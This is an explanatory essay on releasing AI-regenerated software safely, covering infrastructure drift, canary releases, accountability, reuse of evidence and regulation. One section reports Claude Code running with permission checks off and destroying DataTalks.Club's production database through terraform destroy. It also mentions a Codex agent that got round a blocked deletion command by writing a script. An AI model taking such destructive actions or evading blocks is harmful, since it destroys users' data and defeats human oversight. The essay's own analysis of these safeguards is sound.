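*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews at a major cloud provider, that engineers bypass such tools when they need an immediate fix, want to try several settings quickly, or turn on extra logging to look for a fault. Their manual edits cause drift when nobody copies them into the configuration. *RIVA* (2026) points out that drift can also begin without a manual edit, if a provider creates a resource with a setting missing and reports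 no error.

Terraform can use a refresh-only plan to list changes to the resources it manages without undoing them. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* demonstrates this with a server whose access rules someone has edited by hand. The team then decides whether to add the edit to the configuration or let the next run revert it. HCP Terraform can run a similar check periodically, but according to HashiCorp's *Health*, it cancels the check whenever a new run starts. The check may therefore never finish if an agent applies changes all day.

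HashiCorp acknowledges that Terraform also can't detect resources it has never managed, or programs that someone has installed inside a server. Yang and colleagues' system, NSync, fills part of this gap by reading the provider's own log of changes. A language model infers what the engineer wanted and proposes an edit to the configuration. In 372 simulated cases, at least one of three attempts was correct 97% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. With a single attempt, NSync averaged 80%, which is the more relevant figure for a team that can't easily tell which of three proposals is right. Making a new plan provides a partial check, because Terraform should no longer propose to undo the emergency edit if the configuration now includes it.

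A hand edit to generated code is just as easy to lose. Phoenix stops until someone has classified the edit, but without such a tool, the next full regeneration leaves it out.

### The agent that destroyed DataTalks.Club's production system

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses, and has taught Terraform himself. The deletion of its database, mentioned above, happened on 26 February 2026, when his coding agent, Claude Code, destroyed the whole system behind the courses. Fortune (2026) reported the incident, and the details come from Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and from a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

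1. Grigorev wanted to host a second website. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he added it to the Terraform configuration that already managed the course platform. Claude advised keeping them separate, and he overruled it.
2. He was working on a new laptop. The state file was still on the old one, although he thought it was in shared storage. Without it, Terraform had no record that the course platform existed, so it planned to create about 100 resources when he expected five or six.
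3. The agent was running with its permission checks turned off, and it began to apply the plan before he had taken in the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.
4. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, which it did one at a time through AWS's command line. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including the real state file, to the new laptop as an archive.
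5. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. This replaced the state file there with the one for the production system, and Grigorev didn't notice.
6. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the cleanup. In the interview, Grigorev remembers agreeing with the idea. His first account says only that he didn't stop it. The command ran with automatic approval and deleted everything in the production state file, including the database, the network and the load balancers.

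The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Its automatic backups were gone too, because AWS deletes them with the database unless the customer chooses to keep them. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* says these backups can't be recovered, but *Deleting a DB instance* says AWS support may be able to restore a deleted database for up to six days.

AWS restored its internal copy about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. The last nightly backup was from 2 a.m., and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m. If AWS restored that backup, up to 21 hours of students' work could have been missing, though Grigorev doesn't mention any loss. He now pays about 10% more for AWS because he had to upgrade his support contract to get help quickly.

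Several ordinary precautions would have prevented the loss or limited it:

| Precaution | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| state file in shared storage | Terraform would have recognised the course platform, and there would have been no duplicates to delete |
| separate configuration for the new website | cleaning up the new site would not have involved the course platform |
| a person reading the final plan | the list would have included the production database |
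| `prevent_destroy` on the database | Terraform would have rejected the whole plan |
| AWS's deletion protection | the database would have survived, though not necessarily the servers and network |
| no production access for the agent | the agent's command would have failed |

Reading the plan had already helped once that evening, when its count of 100 resources showed that the state file was missing. The agent's explanation for using `terraform destroy` was reasonable, and would have been correct a few minutes earlier, when the other state file was in use. Grigorev judged the command by that explanation instead of checking the list of resources, which would have shown him that the situation had changed.

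Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude. He now reviews each plan, runs the commands himself, and keeps backups outside both the database and Terraform. Each night, a program restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and runs a query to check that the new database works. He doubts that blocking particular commands is enough, and cites a post about another agent, Codex, which couldn't run a deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. For serious systems, he recommends giving the agent no access to production. He still keeps everything in one AWS account because separate accounts seem too much work for one person.

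### What a Terraform plan can't predict

Terraform can produce a useful plan because it applies a few fixed rules to a known list of objects. A language model that writes a new refund service has no equivalent list of effects on behavior. The service's behavior depends on every request it might receive and all the data it has stored, and no general method can find every difference in behavior between two arbitrary programs. Behavioral comparison finds differences only for the inputs the team tries.

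Even a perfect Terraform plan doesn't show what changed inside the program. To release version 2, the shop might change one setting, the name of the program file that the servers run. The plan would read "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy" whether version 2 only shortened the refund window or also paid every repeated request twice.

Full regeneration also differs from replacing an immutable server because nobody has run the new program in production. When Honeycomb kills a server, its replacement can run the same software as before. Majors wants code to become as replaceable as servers, but says the tools for this "do not exist yet". Drawing on Chad Fowler, Majors also argues that fresh code is dangerous mainly when its effects go unobserved, and that a system with stable contracts, strong evaluations, continuous monitoring and clear rollback paths can tolerate it. Monitoring and rollback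 matter most once real customers are using the program.

### A release procedure for the refund service

Suppose the shop has added requirement 41 and generated a corrected version 2. It could release that version in four steps (all the figures below are invented).

**Write an effect plan.** This is one document that lists everything the release should change:

| Part of the system | Expected effect | Where the prediction comes from |
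|---|---|---|
| Servers | all eight run the new program file | Terraform plan |
| Database | no tables or columns change | migration files |
| Permissions | none change | Terraform plan and observed access |
| Refunds | the service refuses digital goods after day 14 if the customer paid on or after 1 March | requirement 12 and behavioral comparison |

The approver needs to know that the last row is less certain than the others, because it depends on which inputs the team tried.

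**The shop first sends 1% of customers to version 2** and leaves the rest on version 1, which is called a canary release. It should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise, a customer whom version 2 refuses on day 20 could try again and get the money from version 1. Both versions must also use the same list of paid requests.

Sending version 2 a small share of traffic limits the damage from a fault but makes rare faults harder to find. If the service gets 20,000 requests a day, a 1% share is 200 requests. A good chance of catching a one-in-20,000 fault takes 60,000 requests, which would take 300 days at 1% of traffic, 30 days at 10%, and three days at full traffic. Because 300 days is too long to wait, the team should use the 1% stage to find common faults and provoke rare ones itself by sending pairs of identical requests for test purchases, including pairs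 that arrive at the same moment.

**Decide in advance when to stop.** The shop could return everyone to version 1 automatically if any of these happens:

- The payment provider's log contains two payments for one request ID.
- Refunds for any purchase add up to more than its price.
- More than 1% of answers take over two seconds.
- A server is running a program file whose hash isn't in the provenance record.

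The program that checks these conditions should not be part of the generated code, and it must be able to act without waiting for a person. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had warnings that nobody acted on. In July 2012 it installed new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one and no second technician checked. That server still had a decade-old function, and the new release reused the switch that had once activated it, according to the official order quoted in jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that the firm's systems sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened on 1 August. In the next 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it eventually lost over $460 million. Installing code in stages protects a firm only if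 the new code handles real work at each stage and something checks the results.

Version 1 should stay installed, with its libraries and settings, until version 2 has handled full traffic for perhaps a month. It must also be able to read whatever version 2 stores. If something goes wrong, the shop should go back to this exact program instead of regenerating the service, because nobody would have used a new version written in a hurry. Version 1 would again accept returns of digital goods until day 30, and the publishers no longer reimburse those refunds. The shop should decide beforehand whether to accept that cost or pause refunds for digital goods.

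Switching back to an earlier version of a program doesn't undo what the newer version has already done. Fowler lists "Rollback is trivial" among the advantages of replacing code, which is fair if rollback means only switching programs. Suppose version 2 still pays twice when two copies of a request arrive together, and a network fault causes this for 40 customers, who receive an extra $25 each. The automatic stop prevents further double payments, but the $1,000 is already in customers' bank accounts. To get it back, the shop has to ask the customers or start new transactions, and it may not recover all of it.

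Restoring the database to its state before the release would make matters worse. The payments would still have happened, but the shop would lose its record of them and the IDs of the requests it had paid. If an app then repeated one of those requests, even version 1 would pay it again. The shop should keep the current data and correct the affected accounts one by one.

The shop can make some payments reversible by delaying them. During the first few weeks, version 2 could queue each approved refund for a day so that a separate program can check for duplicates before the refund goes to the payment provider. If the shop has to go back to version 1, it can still cancel the wrong payments in the queue. Customers would wait a day longer for their money, which is probably acceptable for a few weeks.

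## Establishing who is accountable

Going back to version 1 stops the double payments, but someone still has to find out why the shop released version 2 and who should have prevented it. Suppose the shop had installed the first version 2, the one without requirement 41, and in March a customer received the same $25 refund twice. (The details of this case are invented.)

### Five people and one double payment

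The provenance record already shows that no requirement or test covered repeated requests and that the generator couldn't read version 1. To find out why, the investigator questions the people behind each entry.

| Person | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the specification | Why did no requirement cover repeated requests? | The author didn't know that the app repeats requests. |
| Owner of the evaluation suite | Why did no test cover them? | The owner's job was to test the written requirements. |
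| Operator of the generator | Why couldn't the model read version 1? | The operator had instructions to block access to it. |
| Approver | Why did you approve version 2? | Every test had passed, and the shop's rules didn't call for reading the code or comparing the two versions. |
| Supplier of the model | Did the model change or malfunction that week? | No. The supplier can't know whether this shop needed the protection. |

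All five answers can be true, and everyone may have followed instructions. The protection was in version 1, but nobody had the job of finding out what version 1 did beyond its requirements before the shop replaced it. Whoever set up the process and left that job out is therefore mainly responsible. The approver, R. Osei, is partly responsible, because approving a release means deciding that the checks are enough, and Osei could have asked for a comparison with version 1.

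Other findings would lead to other people. If requirement 41 had existed without a test, the investigator would turn to the owner of the evaluation suite. If a test had failed and the shop released the program anyway, the approver would have to explain why. If the supplier had replaced the model without changing its name, the supplier would be partly accountable, and so would an operator who could have locked the model version and didn't.

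Fowler gives an example in which an investigator can find the cause from the record alone. A team generated a program from version 2.3 of its specification but checked it against version 2.1 of its evaluation suite, so the latest change went untested. An investigator could quickly notice this if the team labels every revision of the suite with the revision of the specification it covers. The refund service's record lists the two revisions only as 58 and 31, which doesn't show whether they belong together.

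### Passing the checks and having permission to release

Osei had a report in which every test passed. That is evidence about the program, but it doesn't give anyone permission to install it. Koch separates the two in a sequence of six steps, each of which depends on the one before:

| Step | What it means for version 2's test report |
|---|---|
| Present | the report exists |
| Structurally complete | it identifies the program, the tests and the results |
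| Sufficient | with the other evidence, it covers everything the shop requires before a release |
| Admissible | it concerns this exact program and the rules now in force |
| Eligible | the approvals are valid, the checkers were independent enough, and someone has dealt with the known risks |
| Authorized | a final check just before installation confirms that all this still holds |

The final check matters because a generator can replace a whole program in minutes. Suppose Osei approves version 2 at 4 p.m., and at 5 p.m. the operator runs the generator again to correct a spelling mistake in a message. The new program may pass all 212 tests, but Osei hasn't approved it. In Koch's design, the installation software compares the hashes of the program and the rules with those in the approval. It also checks that the approver still has the authority and that nobody has already used the approval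 for another release.

Koch grades a reviewer's independence in five levels. At the lowest, an agent checks its own work. The next three levels use a fresh session, a separate reviewing role with protected tests, and an identified person or system that can't change the program, the rules or the criteria. The highest level requires a separate qualified person, team or organisation. A second AI reviewer may find more bugs, but it adds no authority. Using a different model or prompt doesn't by itself raise a reviewer to the top two levels.

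Sometimes a team has good reason to release software that has failed a check. If version 2 had failed its speed test just before the publishers' new terms began, a manager might have waived that test for a week. Koch would record the result as "waived", never as "passed", with the manager's name and an end date. Without a waiver, the team could not release the software just by postponing the repair.

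None of this would have stopped the double payment. Koch excludes mistakes in requirements that a team has already accepted, so version 2 could have gone through all six steps. The records would have shown that Osei had the authority to release it and that the test report was genuine. That would have narrowed the investigation, but investigators would still have had to find the missing rule themselves.

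### When earlier evidence still counts

A team that repeats every check after every change spends a lot of time confirming what it already knows. If it reuses old results, it needs a rule for when they still apply. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set six conditions for accepting a stored result:

1. Someone with authority over that check signed it.
2. The rules for the check are the same.
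3. The intended use and setting are the same.
4. Every input on the check's list of dependencies has the same hash as before.
5. The result isn't too old.
6. The check passed.

They built a gate that applies these conditions and tried to get past it in nine ways, for example by editing a failed result or having a team sign its own. The gate stopped eight of the attempts, while one that only verified signatures and a few basics stopped three, and one that accepted the planning software's choice of checks stopped one. The attempt that got past all three gates changed how a fairness test defined its groups. That definition wasn't on the test's list of dependencies, so all the listed inputs still matched and the old result looked valid.

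Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public machine-learning projects to find out how often such lists are incomplete. The projects use DVC, a tool that divides the work into stages such as cleaning data, training a model and measuring its accuracy. DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or a declared input has changed. They compared five rules and counted the commits in which a rule reused at least one outdated result.

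| Rule | Stages rerun | Commits with outdated reuse (code and settings) | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the declared inputs | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Also follow the code each stage imports | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also rerun Python stages when the environment changes | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Follow the declared inputs, but rerun everything after a change nobody declared | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

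Some outdated results were still correct. In a sample of 40 cases, 36 involved a real undeclared dependency, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result. This suggests that reused results were misleading in about 1.2% of commits. Evaluation stages, whose results a team would use to approve a release, were affected most often.

The improvement from 3.3% to 0.4% is partly a result of how it was measured. The researchers identified outdated results by analysing the code that each stage imports, and the third rule follows those same imports. Both methods would miss a file whose name the program works out while running, so the true rate is probably above 0.4%. Many of the projects are also coursework or personal experiments. Following imports is still clearly worth doing, since it adds so little overhead.

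The assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, uses its pipeline to estimate home values for tax purposes. In January 2024 a developer corrected one line in the script that measures how fair the estimates are. The script wasn't declared as an input, so DVC would have kept the old measurements. In a replay of the office's commits, DVC reused outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits made before the office declared its scripts in August 2024, and in none of the 141 made after.

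Rerunning a random sample of reused checks is a weaker safeguard. If a team reruns a fraction ρ of them, an undeclared dependency that matters in n releases goes undetected with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, or 35% for a 10% sample and ten releases. When a sampled check reveals a missing dependency, the team should doubt the whole list of declared dependencies. In the replay, declaring only the dependencies that a 10% sample exposed reduced the number of commits with outdated reuse by at most 22%, compared with up to 55% for switching to automatic lists after the first discovery.

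Full regeneration leaves much less to reuse, because all results from checking the refund service's code no longer apply once a new version replaces it. A review of requirement 12 or of the test suite can remain valid, because neither depends on the code. If the shop regenerates only the 300 lines that decide whether a purchase qualifies, it can also keep some results for the payment code.

Evidence can expire even when the service hasn't changed. If the developers of the customer's app shorten its timeout from five seconds to two, the app will retry more requests, and an old load test will no longer describe real traffic. The test's list of dependencies should therefore include the app's version.

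### Code generators in aviation

Aviation regulators have long had rules for generated code. DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools developers use. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), accepts both standards as one way, though not the only way, to satisfy the agency. DO-178C assigns software a level based on the harm a failure could do, with level A for the most serious.

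A tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it replaces or reduces work that the standard requires, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper without official force. Compilers usually don't need it, because developers test the compiled program. If a generator produces Level A code from diagrams and nobody reviews the code against them, it needs the highest qualification level and must meet 76 objectives. Most tools only check software and must meet 14 objectives.

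Companies do qualify code generators. Thales built one that turns a structured description into source code for Level B software and qualified it at the second-highest level, as Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) reports.

A developer could use a language model without qualifying it and verify all the code by the usual methods. That saves the effort of writing the code but none of the checking. To skip some of the checking, the developer would have to qualify the model, and several things stand in the way:

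- **Stating what the tool does.** *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches programs for errors, lists what qualification would require of it, beginning with a document that defines its intended behavior and limits. A generator with a fixed input format can have such a document. It's hard to imagine one for a model that accepts any English text.
- **Repeatability.** The previous edition, DO-178B, allowed qualification only for deterministic tools. A research report by the FAA, the US regulator, quotes an official interpretation that relaxed this for tools whose varying outputs are all demonstrably correct, but not for tools that affect the final program on the aircraft. Repeatable kernels could now help a model meet the strict version. It is less clear whether regulators would still apply the rule in this form under DO-178C.
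- **Simple output.** The same report describes what had helped developers qualify generators. The code was a plain sequence of calls to a library that people had written by hand and fully verified, and the generator produced nothing if an error occurred. Language models usually write much freer code, and they tend to produce something even when the input is faulty.
- **The tools behind the tool.** For the four highest qualification levels, the Forum for Aeronautical Software says that tools used to build the tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, that might include much of the software used to train it.
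- **Updates.** A company can reuse a qualification without further work only if the tool's version, requirements and operating environment stay the same, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). Otherwise it has to analyse what the change affects, and it carries the burden of proof. A hosted model that changes every few months would need this constantly.

A current language model seems very unlikely to qualify as a generator of unreviewed Level A code, although none of these texts excludes language models by name. A more promising approach is to have the model write a small conventional generator, such as the program that turns the shop's table of refund windows into code, and qualify that generator instead.

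AI reviewers raise the same problem. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* quotes a separate category for checking tools whose results a developer uses to justify skipping other work. EASA's table puts such tools at a higher qualification level than ordinary checking tools when the software is Level A or B. If a company dropped human code review because a model had approved the code, that model would presumably need qualification too.

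EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* distinguishes minor from major changes to an approved aircraft. A change is major if, for example, it needs considerable new evidence or a method of proof that the agency hasn't accepted before. The UK CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline* counts any change to Level A or B code as major unless it only varies a parameter within a range the developer has already verified.

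If the refund service were Level A software, changing the refund window from 30 days to 14 could be a minor change, provided the developer had verified every window from 1 to 60 days. Regenerating all 4,000 lines to get the same 14-day window would be a major change. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) notes that a different code generator, or different options for the same one, may change the code, so the developer should analyse the effect.

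### Medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes a cleared medical device generally needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance, first finalised in December 2024, a plan consists of the planned modifications, the procedure for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can make the authorised changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

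This resembles fixing the acceptance conditions before a generator runs. But the guidance covers devices that contain AI, such as a scanner whose manufacturer retrains its model on new images. Conventional software that an AI wrote is a different case. A manufacturer might propose a plan that allows regeneration within fixed limits, but under the guidance the plan should describe specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and a plan that lets any line change does not do that.

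### EU cybersecurity and product liability law

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) applies to products with digital elements sold in the EU. It would probably cover the shop's app if the shop supplies the app as part of its business. It could also cover the refund service as the app's remote data processing, because the app can't arrange refunds without that service.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a change to a product already on the market is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. The manufacturer must then establish compliance again. Anyone else who makes such a change and supplies the result takes on a manufacturer's duties. As adopted, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and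 most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Those later duties apply to products sold before that date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, so one weekly regeneration could make an old app subject to them.

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. A manufacturer is also liable for defects introduced by later updates under its control. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. It therefore does not cover the double refund, but it might cover an update that erased customers' saved games.

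The directive also makes good records more valuable. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers makers of defective components, but it is unclear whether that includes the model's supplier, because a model that only wrote the code isn't obviously a component of the finished app.

### The payment-card standard

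PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, applies to organisations that handle card data or can affect its security. If the refund service only sends purchase numbers to the payment provider, many of the standard's requirements may not apply to the shop.

Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, requires organisations to review their own software for security weaknesses before release. If the review is manual, someone other than the code's author who knows secure coding must do it, and management must approve the result. Each change also needs a stated reason, an assessment of its effect on security, tests, a documented approval and a way to return to a secure state.

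The standard assumes that a program has an identifiable author. If a model wrote the code, an organisation could argue that anyone may review it, including the person who wrote the prompt, but that person's review would not be independent. The safest reading is to treat everyone who directed the generation as an author and have someone else review the code.

### Whether a full rewrite is a new product

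These rules depend mostly on risk, purpose and evidence, and none depends on how many lines changed. A complete rewrite can therefore count as an ordinary change, and a small edit can require a new assessment.

| Rules | How they would probably treat a full rewrite | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | a major change for Levels A and B, but not in itself a new aircraft | when Level C code is "deeply changed"; the UK's example is re-engineering alongside a change of processor |
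| FDA | a change that the manufacturer has to assess, and not automatically a new device | whether a plan approved in advance can cover regenerated code |
| Cyber Resilience Act | neither a substantial modification nor a new product if compliance and purpose stay the same | how much evidence shows that compliance is unaffected when every line is new |
| Product Liability Directive | an update, unless it meets the test for a substantial modification, which can restart the ten-year limit on claims | whether replacing all the code adds a risk in itself |
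| PCI DSS | a change, and probably a "significant" one, since the standard's examples include replacing software that handles card data | whether every weekly regeneration counts as a replacement |

Frequent regeneration may therefore be legal in all these fields but impractical in some. A company that has to show every week that 4,000 new lines are as safe as the 4,000 they replace may find anchored regeneration cheaper, even if full regeneration costs almost nothing to run.

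### A minimum division of duties

The shop can avoid the gap the investigator found without a large organisation, as long as it names a person for each decision, including the one that nobody owned.

| Duty | Decides | Should not also | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification owner | what the service must do | approve the release | each change, its reason and who asked for it |
| Evaluation owner | which checks a version must pass | run the generator | which specification revision the checks cover, and every change to a test |
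| Old-behavior owner | whether each unexplained difference from the old version matters | run the generator | the differences and the decision on each |
| Generator operator | which model, settings and inputs to use | change the tests or approve the release | the run, including failed attempts |
| Release approver | whether the evidence is enough | change the program or the criteria | what they read, the program's hash, and any waivers with their end dates |

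Three people can cover all five duties. One owns the specification and runs the generator, another looks after the tests and the comparison with the old version, and a third approves releases. With only two people, the one who approves the release would also control either the program or the tests, which falls short of Koch's fourth level of independence. That may be acceptable for the layout of the refund page, but not for the code that makes payments.

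The model shouldn't hold any of these duties, and the shop can enforce this through permissions. Mandl and colleagues note, for example, that GitHub's cloud version of Copilot can't approve or merge its own changes. They also recommend letting an agent stop and ask for help when a requirement is ambiguous. The question should go to the specification owner, who can answer it for every later version as well as the current one.

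Besides the provenance record, the shop should keep a dated list of who held each duty, every approval and waiver, and the dependencies of any result it reused. For products under the EU directive, ten years is a sensible minimum for keeping these records, because most claims can arise within that time. The shop's contract with the model's supplier should require notice before the model changes.

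Many more people should be able to stop a release than to approve one. Anyone on call should be able to return customers to version 1 at night without finding Osei first. They should record the reason, and the release approver should decide in the morning whether version 2 may run again.
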